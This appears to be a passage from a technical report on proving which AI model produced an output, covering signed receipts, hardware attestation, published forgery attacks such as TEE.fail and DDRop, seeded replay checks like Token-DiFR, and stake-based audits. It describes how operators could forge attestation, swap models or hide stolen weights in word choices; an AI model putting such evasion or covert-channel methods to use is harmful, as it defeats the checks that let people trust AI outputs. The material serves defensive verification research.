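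Neither comparison can detect an output that never entered the log. A provider could run the review five times, log the most flattering result and discard the others. AIR receipts carry a sequence number, and a gap in the numbers may reveal a missing receipt, but the count starts again whenever the program restarts. Tsyrulnikov also discusses registering receipts with an independent log, which would reliably record when each receipt arrived but couldn't detect one that the provider never submitted. Clients can partly solve this by refusing any output without an inclusion proof. This ensures that every review they accept is in the log, but the four discarded attempts would still be missing from it.

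Like a blockchain, a log preserves false statements as well as true ones, but when an investigation starts, the provider can't correct a false entry without being detected.

A log that contains only hashes is of little use in a dispute if everyone has lost the original text. *EigenAI* (2026) therefore has the operator encrypt the request and the output and post them to a public data service together with the signed receipt.

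### Stolen keys and false dates

A signature identifies the key that was used, but someone other than the provider may have used it. If a thief steals a provider's private key in March 2027, the thief can sign a receipt dated December 2026, and the signature will look the same as the provider's own. Chueayen acknowledges that the format provides no way to distinguish genuine old receipts from such forgeries. A dishonest provider can also use the theft to disown an embarrassing receipt by blaming the thief.

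Keeping the key inside hardware makes it harder to steal. In the fullest use of AIR, the program generates its key inside the TEE and may use it only for receipts. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* instead uses a TPM, a small security chip that never releases its private key. Someone who takes over the computer might still get the chip to sign false records, but only while they have access.

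Tsyrulnikov describes an attack that works even if the verifier checks the quote's hash. An attacker breaks into the program, copies its signing key and obtains a fresh quote, perhaps for a different program. The attacker then uses the stolen key to sign false receipts that contain the new quote's hash, so both the signature and the hash pass. The attack fails if the verifier also checks that the quote contains the signing key and that the measurements belong to an acceptable program.

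A receipt's date also needs outside evidence, because the signer fills it in. AIR takes the time from the program's clock, and on Amazon's hardware this clock belongs to the host computer, which the operator may control. A nonce and a log together can narrow down when the receipt was signed. If the buyer creates a random nonce at noon, a receipt that contains it must have been signed after noon. If an independent log includes that receipt in a root published at 12:05, it was signed before 12:05. An auditor who arrives a year later can rely on the log but must trust the buyer about when the nonce was created. Both times apply only to the signature, so the model could have written the review before noon.

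### Advances in cryptography

Receipts are also secure only if nobody can work out a private key from its public key. Both drafts use Ed25519, whose security rests on a hard mathematical problem about elliptic curves. Chueayen warns that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge these signatures, and AI research may have shortened the time until that is possible.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. They said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies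 plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Three days earlier, two other agencies and the NSA, which breaks codes and protects communications for the US government, had also judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". But a separate NSA advisory told operators of national security systems to check where they use certain algorithms, including the family that contains Ed25519. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from this list that Ed25519 and other 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already named the alternatives that this advisory allows, so he would expect a similar list even without a new attack. The public documents don't show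 which reading is right, but designing a new receipt format that can't move away from Ed25519 would be unwise.

Both drafts leave room for a post-quantum signature algorithm, though neither defines one. A Chueayen receipt has a version number that determines the signature algorithm, and AIR would need a new profile, the draft's term for a version of its rules. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes and the smallest signature under ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, takes 2,420 bytes, so a receipt would grow to a few kilobytes, which is not a serious obstacle. On Intel's hardware, the attestation quotes would also have to change, because Intel signs them with another 256-bit curve. The Ethereum blockchain also uses such curves to authorise transactions, so on-chain records of an agent's reputation would face the same risk.

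In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was at risk, but the attack is a reason to keep the signature algorithm replaceable even after moving to post-quantum standards.

Switching to a new signature algorithm protects only new receipts. If Ed25519 breaks in 2028, anyone with the means will be able to forge a receipt dated 2026. Logs offer some protection because a Merkle tree relies on hashes, not elliptic curves. If several independent parties save a log's root in 2026, an auditor can later confirm that a receipt under that root existed then, and a forgery from 2028 would have no valid inclusion proof. This works only for receipts logged before forgery becomes possible.

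## Attested inference in trusted hardware, and how attestations were forged

An AIR receipt links an output to a model only if the verifier can trust the hardware quote that goes with it. Remote attestation is the process of making and checking such quotes.

On today's servers, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine (VM). A VM is a complete computer simulated in software. One server can run many VMs under a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read and change their memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a confidential VM's memory and keep the hypervisor out of it. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends this protection to the GPU, the chip that does most of a model's calculations. An AI service needs protection on both chips because, as Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains, a program on the ordinary processor handles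 the client's text and the model's weights.

### Attesting one review

Suppose the provider of review 17 runs an open-weight model on a server with an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe how the Intel and Nvidia checks work. With hashes of the weights and the output added, the whole procedure could run as follows:

1. The server starts a confidential VM, and Intel's firmware hashes its initial contents. Each layer of software then hashes the next one before running it, up to the program that runs the model. These hashes are the measurements.
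2. The program sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns a signed report on its firmware and settings that includes the nonce. The program checks that the signature traces back to Nvidia, that Nvidia has not revoked the certificates, and that the firmware matches Nvidia's published values.
3. The program hashes the model's weights as it loads them.
4. The buyer sends its code with a nonce of its own, and the model writes the review. The program then calculates d = H(nonce, weights, GPU report, prompt, output), where H is a hash function.
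5. The program asks Intel's firmware for a report. The report contains the measurements and a 64-byte field that the program can fill as it likes, and the program puts d there.
6. The Quoting Enclave, a small Intel program in a separate TEE on the same server, signs the report. The result is the quote.
7. The buyer recalculates d and checks the signature. The signing key has a certificate from a key that belongs to that one processor, the Provisioning Certification Key, which in turn has a certificate from Intel.

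The buyer's nonce stops the provider from reusing a quote from an earlier job. To save time, AIR normally uses one quote from start-up instead of making one for every output.

The buyer also has to find out which program the measurements stand for. Reading the provider's source code isn't enough, because the provider may have compiled something else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends a reproducible build, which turns the same source code into an identical file every time. The buyer, or an auditor it trusts, can then build the program and compare its measurements with those in the quote. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the program with its libraries. If that isn't possible, the paper suggests analysing the finished file to see whether it matches the source.

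Measurements taken at start-up don't show what happened afterwards. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common tool for managing programs in the cloud, can normally open a command line with root access inside a confidential VM without changing its start-up measurements. Their system, EnclaveX, therefore adds an operating-system module that hashes the AI application while it runs. A separate service checks this hash before giving the application any decryption keys. The module also disables memory dumps, so an administrator who gets into the VM can't simply copy the application's memory.

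### If nobody measures the weights

Step 3 is easy to leave out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program in the TEE be a generic loader, which receives encrypted weights, decrypts them and runs the model. One loader can serve many models and rarely needs changes, but its measurement is the same whichever model it loads. A provider could advertise a 70-billion-parameter model, load an 8-billion-parameter one and still pass the checks on both chips, because Intel's measurements cover the loader and Nvidia's report covers the GPU's firmware. The buyer would know which program handled its code but not which weights produced the review.

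An intruder could exploit the same gap. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) mentions Sleepy Pickle, an attack that swaps a model's weights while the software loads them. The attack hides its code in the model's file, so a program could detect the change by comparing the file's hash with a trusted value before opening it.

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, a key server releases the decryption key for the weights only to a program whose quote it has checked. This assures the model's owner that no other program can read the weights. The client learns little from this check about which model is running, because the owner can encrypt any model it chooses.

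If the provider keeps the system prompt in a settings file outside the measured code, it can change the prompt without changing the measurements. If the program includes a separate hash of the system prompt in d, a buyer who isn't allowed to read the prompt could still see whether it had changed since the last review.

### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows a model down. Both work at Confidential.ai, which develops attestation software. They ran each workload with the protection on and off, on one server with an Intel processor and eight Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) GPUs.

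| Workload | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, with improved software | under 1% |
| Four GPUs running a 229-billion-parameter model | about 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs running the same model | about 3% |
| One GPU running an 8-billion-parameter model on standard software | 34–39% |
| Training a model on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPU calculates about as fast as before, and the losses come from encrypted communication. For example, sending one command from the processor to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands each time the model produced another token, which adds up to:

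185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

This closely matches the measured increase from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of the delay by recording a long series of commands and sending them together. Similarly, the 34–39% loss arose because the processor had to wait for each new token to come back from the GPU before continuing. Software patches removed nearly all of that loss.

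Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up because encryption takes 10–18% of the available bandwidth. Splitting a model over fewer GPUs or generating longer answers reduces the loss. On eight GPUs, the loss was about 14% for 256-token answers but only a few per cent for 2,048-token answers.

Schambach and colleagues found a much larger overhead, between 35% and 63%, on an older H200 GPU. They used a small model, which spends less time calculating, so fixed delays make up a larger share of the total time. The Blackwell results suggest that better software could remove much of this overhead, though the two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation, so a fresh quote for every review would add to the delay they measured.

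### Services built for privacy

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Before a device sends a request, it checks the server's attestation. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published at the launch in 2024, describes how the device encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match a publicly logged software release can read it.

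PCC originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run on Google Cloud, using Intel TDX and Nvidia GPUs. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the GPUs are Blackwell models and that Google's Titan security chip helps check that each server starts correctly. Besides using confidential VMs, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service and requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could expose user data. The extension launched as a preview, and Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. According to InfoQ (2026), the certificate company DigiCert provides a further independent check.

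Apple lists five core requirements for PCC. Servers must not keep a user's data after answering, and technical controls must enforce the privacy promises. Administrators must have no special access, attackers must be unable to single out one user's requests, and outside researchers must be able to verify all of this. None of the five covers which model wrote an answer. The device also checks the server before the answer is generated. This check can be enough for the device, which receives the answer over an encrypted connection, but it doesn't by itself let the user show anyone else where the text came from.

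Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper describes a reference design rather than a running service, and it too is mainly about confidentiality. The design is meant to hide clients' data from the companies that run the model, and the model's weights from the company that hosts it. An optional feature lets clients confirm that they have reached the real inference system. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a commercial service, Model Vault Encrypted, which is meant to prevent everyone involved in running it, including Cohere, from reading prompts or responses.

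Any of these systems could probably be extended to attest model identity with little extra work, because the protected program already handles the weights and the text. The program would need to hash both and include the hashes in data that the hardware attests. If a company kept its weights secret, users would still have to trust it about which hash belongs to which model.

Privacy checks have failed in ways that also matter for model identity. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* reported a flaw in Apple's PCC that let an attacker reach files outside the folder a program was meant to use. Apple paid the researcher $150,000. The flawed program could still have passed attestation, because a measurement identifies the code but doesn't show that it is free of bugs.

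The same month, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covered research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. His team tested seven ways of tying a quote to an encrypted web connection. None of them stopped an attack in which the client checks a genuine server but sends its data to a compromised one. The affected systems included Meta's private AI system for WhatsApp. If a quote contains a hash of the output, altering the review on its way to the buyer would cause a mismatch, but the hash would not keep the buyer's code secret.

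### TEE.fail

All these checks assume that an attacker can't obtain the keys used to sign a quote. In October 2025, a team led from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) that an attacker could. They placed a small device called an interposer between a server's processor and its memory to record the encrypted data passing between them. The equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

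The attack works because the memory encryption in these servers is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted value. Someone watching the memory can't read a value directly but can see when it comes back. Once they learn what an encrypted value stands for, they can read it whenever it reappears in that place. When a processor signs something, it looks up a series of values that depend on the private key. By recognising the encrypted versions of those values, the team could work out the key.

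An earlier Intel design for PCs had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel moved to weaker encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which connects a quote to Intel in step 7. They took it from a server with Intel's best security rating, "UpToDate", so the latest patches had not protected it. With that key they could sign a quote on any computer, containing any measurements and any value of d, and the certificates would still lead back to Intel.

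The team also defeated the GPU check without breaking Nvidia's chips. A client normally relies on the measured program to check the GPU in the program's server, but a forged quote can describe a program that isn't running in a TEE. The team could present a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as its own. In one demonstration, an application for chatting with a language model passed Nvidia's attestation while its workload ran without TEE protection. "We can read your data and even provide you with incorrect output", the researchers said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News, which reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the lab.

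An operator with such a key could write review 17 with a cheap model on an ordinary computer and sign a quote that contains the expensive model's hash. The buyer's checks would all pass, and only a statistical audit of many answers might reveal the swapping.

On AMD's servers, the team extracted private signing keys from a confidential VM even with AMD's Ciphertext Hiding switched on, which stops the hypervisor from seeing the encrypted memory. A program that signs receipts with a key in its memory could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

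Two similar attacks had appeared a few weeks earlier. WireTap, also from the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers, recorded encrypted memory in much the same way. Battering RAM interfered with memory addresses, so the processor read from or wrote to the wrong place. Both worked only on DDR4 servers, while TEE.fail also works on the newer DDR5.

Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks like TEE.fail out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Both companies design these TEEs for data centres that guard their own hardware. Chuang and colleagues object that many services, especially blockchain services, use TEEs so that clients don't have to trust the operator. Intel also told them that it can't change the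 memory encryption in its current processors with an update.

### Newer forgeries

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can forge a quote without stealing a key. The attack uses an interposer, built from $159 of parts, that makes the server lose selected writes to its memory. The processor can verify that the data it reads are properly encrypted but not that they are the latest version, so it uses the old data. On Intel TDX, the team used this to replace the measurement of a malicious VM with that of a trusted one. Intel's software then produced a valid report containing the false measurement. Revoking stolen keys would not prevent this attack, because it does not use one.

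TDX's optional mode with stronger memory protection prevents DDRop from tampering with other customers' VMs, but an attacker can still forge the measurement of their own VM. The attacker needs to open the server only once, for a few minutes, and can do the rest through software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down. DDRop runs at full speed, so it is harder to notice.

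*Mior* (2026), an attack from ETH Zurich, needs no interposer. The attacker must control the server's hypervisor and BIOS (the software that starts the machine), and the server must have a device such as a graphics card attached. As the server starts, an AMD security chip fills in a table of who may use each part of the memory. The attack diverts some of these entries, leaving the table unprotected. In one test, the team copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, whose attestation reports then described the harmless software.

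AMD's design is meant to withstand a hostile hypervisor and BIOS, so it is meant to stop attacks like Mior. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported in November that AMD had listed a firmware fix dated August 12 and planned to send server makers another update in December. The researchers demonstrated the attack on one Zen 5 processor and consider the two previous generations potentially vulnerable.

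These attacks matter for AI services because AMD's processors are also used alongside specialised AI chips. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the first confidential version of Google's AI chip, the TPU, relies on servers with AMD Zen 5 processors.

A verifier can normally reject reports from machines with outdated firmware. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a paper from May 2026, describes a software-only method for extracting the secret from which AMD's older Milan processors derive their report-signing keys. Someone with that secret could make an outdated machine appear up to date.

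*SKYFALL*, published in the same week as Mior, reads data from confidential VMs but does not forge reports directly. In a test, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, and a receipt-signing key might be at risk in the same way. AMD has issued a fix for this attack too.

### Where the server is and who can open it

AMD can patch Mior, but neither company plans to fix the physical attack behind TEE.fail. A verifier worried about physical attacks therefore needs to know where the server is and who can open it, which an ordinary quote doesn't show.

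Verifiers can accept only processors on an approved list, which a trusted party knows to be in secure buildings. An attacker can still extract a key from a server at home, but verifiers will reject its quotes because the processor isn't listed. Verifiers can also require evidence that the server is in a known data centre, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to do. After TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues found several blockchain projects adopting such lists and location checks. Apple's hardware ledger serves a similar purpose.

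Network delays can provide a rough check on location. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, start from the fact that signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a message takes t seconds to reach a server and return, the greatest possible distance is:

distance = ½ × t × 200,000 km

A round trip of 0.79 milliseconds means the server is at most 79 kilometres away. Combined measurements from 168 places located a rented B200 to within 44 kilometres of its advertised data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested.

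A server can't reply faster than light allows, so it can't make itself seem closer than it is, although it can seem further away by delaying its reply. It could, however, pass the messages to an accomplice near the claimed location. Alpay and Alpay try to prevent this by also measuring small timing differences within the GPU, which act as a fingerprint. They tested this on two different GPU models, so their results don't show that it can distinguish two GPUs of the same model. Even a perfect result would only place the GPU within 44 kilometres of a data centre, so it could still be in a garage nearby.

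The risk depends largely on whether the party with a reason to cheat can open the server. Suppose the provider of review 17 rents a confidential VM from a large cloud company. The provider could save money by swapping the model, but to install an interposer it would need help from a data centre technician or someone in the supply chain. Cloud companies can make that harder with guards, cameras and audits. Apple, for example, commissions independent audits of the system that prepares PCC servers for use. Physical attacks are still possible, and De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that a government could force a company to allow one. But in a dispute over which model reviewed some code, a quote from a server known to be in a large cloud is fairly strong evidence if the server's software is up to date.

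The buyer has to confirm that the server is in the cloud. Otherwise the provider could buy its own server, extract the server's key and claim to be using one of Google's servers.

Attestation offers less protection if the cloud company itself sells the model's answers, because the company controls both the hypervisor and physical access to the servers. It would still have to carry out a hardware attack on its own servers and keep its employees quiet, which hardly seems worth the money saved by running a cheaper model.

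Anonymous operators who run their own machines on a network have very different incentives. An operator can spend as long as it likes attacking a server at home, and it keeps whatever it saves by running a cheaper model. If that saves $2 an hour (an invented figure), a $1,000 interposer pays for itself in about three weeks. The operator can also use one stolen key to sign quotes for many computers, at least until someone notices that the quotes all identify the same processor. If a verifier rejects the key, the operator can buy another server and start again under a new name.

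On such a network, a quote alone is weak evidence that the advertised model ran. A list of approved processors would make it stronger, but someone would have to inspect the servers and prevent their owners from tampering with them afterwards. Operators could then no longer join anonymously with a machine at home. An open network would need a way for buyers to check the output without relying on the operator's hardware.

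## Replaying an output with the same random seed

A buyer who can't trust an anonymous operator's hardware can have someone else rerun the model. If review 17 came from an open-weight model, another party could load the weights, enter the same prompt, settings and random seed, and compare the output with the review. The comparison is complicated because a model on ordinary servers doesn't always write the same text from the same inputs.

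### Why two runs can differ

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, because 100.4 rounds down to 100 both times

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101, because 100.8 rounds up

A model's scores for the next token come from long sums, which a GPU splits into parts and calculates in parallel. How it splits them can depend on how many requests it is handling. Providers process different clients' requests together in batches, whose size changes as requests arrive and finish. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that attributes varying outputs mainly to this changing load. According to the analysis, parallel additions finishing in a random order are not the main cause, because models rarely use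 that kind of addition when generating text. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also separates the two causes and concentrates on batches. Review 17 could therefore come out differently because another client's request reached the server at the same moment.

The order of additions also changes between chips and software versions. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, other requests in the batch can affect which parts those are.

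These differences are tiny and usually don't change which token the model picks. But they can change the choice when two tokens are almost tied, and the model then continues from a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0, which removes all deliberate randomness, and produced 80 different texts.

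### Kernels that always add in the same order

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted them. A verifier using these kernels and the same set-up can rerun the model and compare hashes. *EigenAI* reports 10,000 runs on two servers with H100 chips in which every hash matched. During testing, the team traced some differences to faulty memory and solved the problem by switching on error correction.

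When the team compared an H100 with an older A100, none of the hashes matched, although the scores differed by only about 0.0000001. The hashes covered the scores as well as the text, so many of the texts may still have been identical. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a library called RepOps that makes different types of GPU add numbers in the same order. On an A100, RepOps made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model take 98% longer to run. It also supports only 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time, while providers usually run large models with fewer bits per number and on several GPUs.

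Deterministic kernels can also slow down clients who don't need them. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) proposes keeping the fast kernels and padding batches to fixed sizes, because most of these kernels give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of a given shape. According to *Vosti* (2026), the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results must also behave consistently, or it will give the kernels different inputs.

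A model that handles one request at a time on a local machine avoids most of this trouble. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that such a model replays exactly with a fixed seed. But a provider that served clients one at a time would waste most of its hardware capacity.

### How Token-DiFR measures a mismatch

Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, lets a verifier replay an output without requiring the two runs to match exactly. It relies on the way many providers' software chooses tokens. Instead of drawing one random number between 0 and 1, this software adds a separate random number, called Gumbel noise, to the score of every possible token:

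total = score + (temperature × noise)

It then picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with the probability given by the temperature formula at the start of this report. The seed determines all the noise, so a verifier who knows the seed can recreate the noise.

Suppose the provider has returned a review and revealed the seed. The check works as follows:

1. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished review into its own copy of the model, which calculates the scores for every position in one pass. This is typically three to five times as fast as writing the text.
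2. At each position, the verifier adds the noise to the scores and finds the token it would have picked.
3. It subtracts the total of the token in the review from the total of its own token. The difference is the gap.
4. It averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from runs known to be honest.

The verifier calculates the token at each position from the provider's actual text up to that point, so one different token doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

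Here is a single position with three possible tokens and a temperature of 1:

| Token | Score | Noise | Total | Gap if the review contains this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

If the verifier picks a different token from the one in the output, a small numerical difference may explain the mismatch when the two tokens' scores are close, but it is a much less likely explanation when the gap is 2.0. In honest runs of Qwen3-8B, about one token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.2, and one in 10,000 had a gap of about 2 or more. When the provider quantized the model's weights from 16 bits to 4, one token in 100 had a gap above 1.36.

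Software often excludes very unlikely tokens before sampling one, and a token that the verifier would have excluded has an infinite gap. The method caps large gaps so that a single token doesn't dominate the average.

### What the gaps reveal

Karvonen and colleagues report that more than 98% of tokens matched between provider and verifier, though in their detailed results the rate in honest runs ranged from 95%, when the two used different software, to almost 100%. A high match rate is limited evidence of an honest run, because 76–85% of tokens matched even with the wrong seed. The model often gives one token such a high probability that the noise doesn't change which token is chosen. The verifier can learn more from the size of the gaps than from the number of matches.

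The team measured detection with a score called AUC, the chance that a random batch of tokens from a faulty set-up looks more suspicious than a random honest batch. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, when the honest runs came from a mix of GPU set-ups:

| Fault | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
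|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | 0.9218 | 0.9976 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5561 | 0.7016 | 0.7688 |

An AUC of 0.9993 is less impressive if false alarms must be rare. When the team counted only performance at false-alarm rates below 1%, the score for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens fell to 0.9768. Detection of the temperature change was no better than guessing, even with 10,000 tokens, because honest runs on different GPUs varied enough to hide it. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

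A simpler measure, the average improbability of the tokens, did detect the temperature change on mixed hardware. It doesn't need the seed, but a provider running a quantized model can avoid detection by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right. Token-DiFR still detected the quantization after that adjustment. The tests without a shared seed described earlier also give a provider more freedom to manipulate the output, because they accept any text statistically typical of the model.

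Given the result for 4-bit weights, Token-DiFR could plausibly detect a 4-bit model from a single one-page review, which contains several hundred tokens. An unrelated cheap model should leave larger gaps. This matters for a buyer who wants to check one particular output, which the statistical audits couldn't do. However, the team drew its 300 tokens at random from many answers. Tokens from a single review have more in common, so the result might be less clear-cut.

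Small edits are harder to catch. In honest runs of Qwen3-8B, the verifier's settings would have excluded about one token in 2,000. If such tokens are spread evenly, about a quarter of honest 600-token reviews would contain at least one, so a single excluded token doesn't prove tampering.

The seed also limits cherry-picking, which signed receipts and logs can't prevent. If the buyer chooses the seed in advance, the provider gains little from running the review several times, because runs with that seed will be nearly the same and runs with other seeds will fail the check.

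Model owners can use the same property to guard against theft. An attacker who controls a company's servers could smuggle out a model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers, for example by letting each choice between two plausible words stand for a 0 or a 1. A fixed seed leaves few such choices. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues calculate in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) that replay would limit hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The owner would run the checks on a separate, isolated server, so the weights could stay secret.

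Sampling at temperature 0 uses no random noise, so clients can use Token-DiFR on existing services without a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. A high divergence score therefore isn't enough to accuse a company of cheating. A dishonest provider could also get a low score by running the right model only for requests at temperature 0.

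### Activation fingerprints

Tokens carry little information about the calculation behind them, because many slightly different calculations lead to the same token. A provider can give a verifier much more information by recording some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates to produce each token.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. Rounding affects large values less than small ones, so these should be similar on any machine that runs the model as claimed. TOPLOC fits a polynomial through the 128 values and their positions and stores only its coefficients, which take 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 bytes for the complete activations for 32 tokens. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model, finds the largest activations and checks that they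 are close enough to the recorded ones. In the paper's experiments, this always detected a different model, prompt or number format, without false alarms. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold failed to detect smaller changes such as quantization.

An alternative, Activation-DiFR, condenses the thousands of activations for a token into a few numbers, for example eight, by multiplying them by a random matrix that the provider and verifier generate from a shared seed. The verifier then measures the distance between the provider's numbers and its own. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC of 0.9997, and needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

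Neither fingerprint shows that the advertised model generated the text. If a cheaper model writes "no serious bugs found", the provider can feed that sentence into the advertised model, record the resulting activations and attach them to the review. The verifier will repeat the calculation and get the same fingerprint, which shows only that the advertised model processed the text. A person could have written it. Token-DiFR would probably detect the substitution over a few hundred tokens, because the words wouldn't fit the noise from the seed.

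Karvonen and colleagues argue that fingerprints still remove the main motive for cheating, since the provider has to run the expensive model anyway. This is only partly convincing, because a model can process a finished text several times faster than it can generate one. For example, if processing the text with the expensive model takes 25% of the compute needed to generate it with that model, and generating it with the cheap model takes another 5% (both figures are invented), the provider still saves 70%. For important outputs, they recommend using Token-DiFR and Activation-DiFR together.

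### Who can replay an output

To replay an output, a verifier needs the weights, the full prompt, the seed and the exact procedure for choosing tokens. Ordinary clients of closed models don't have the weights. Anthropic could replay an output from Opus 4.7 itself or give an auditor access, but the buyer would then have to trust whoever did the replay.

The buyer can get the weights of an open-weight model but may lack other information needed to replay the output. The agent that sold review 17 would have to hand over its full prompt, perhaps including results from other tools. The provider would have to let clients set the seed, which the free program vLLM already supports. vLLM's code for choosing tokens is also public, but a provider with its own software would need to publish its procedure. Replay is harder still with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up models by letting a smaller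 one propose tokens. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a method for handling this but haven't tested it.

*EigenAI* allows the encrypted requests that its operators publish to be replayed. Several parties each hold a share of the decryption key and release their shares only to a TEE whose quote shows that it runs the approved replay program. This reintroduces the weakness from the previous section, because anyone who can forge a quote could obtain the key and read the clients' data.

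### Random checks backed by a stake

Replaying every output would add substantially to the cost of a service. A cheaper approach is to check a random few and punish cheating heavily. The provider locks up a stake, meaning money that it forfeits if a check shows that it cheated. Suppose cheating on a job gains the provider g, and a verifier checks each job with probability p. The provider keeps g if nobody checks and loses the stake S if somebody does, so cheating doesn't pay on average if:

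p × S > (1 − p) × g

S > g(1 − p) / p

If running a cheaper model saves $0.01 and verifiers check 1% of jobs, the stake must exceed $0.01 × 0.99 / 0.01 = $0.99.

That amount covers only one job. A provider that completes 1,000 jobs before the first check could cheat on all of them, gain about $10 and lose $0.99. Preventing this would require the provider to lock up about $990, or $0.99 for every job that a verifier could still check. If a check recognises a cheat only half the time, the effective value of p falls to 0.5%, and the required stake per job rises to $1.99.

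The gain from cheating can also be much larger than the saving on computing. If a false "no serious bugs found" would let an attacker steal $1 million, the stake would have to be $99 million at the same rate of checking, so a stake based on the cost of running the model would do little to deter them.

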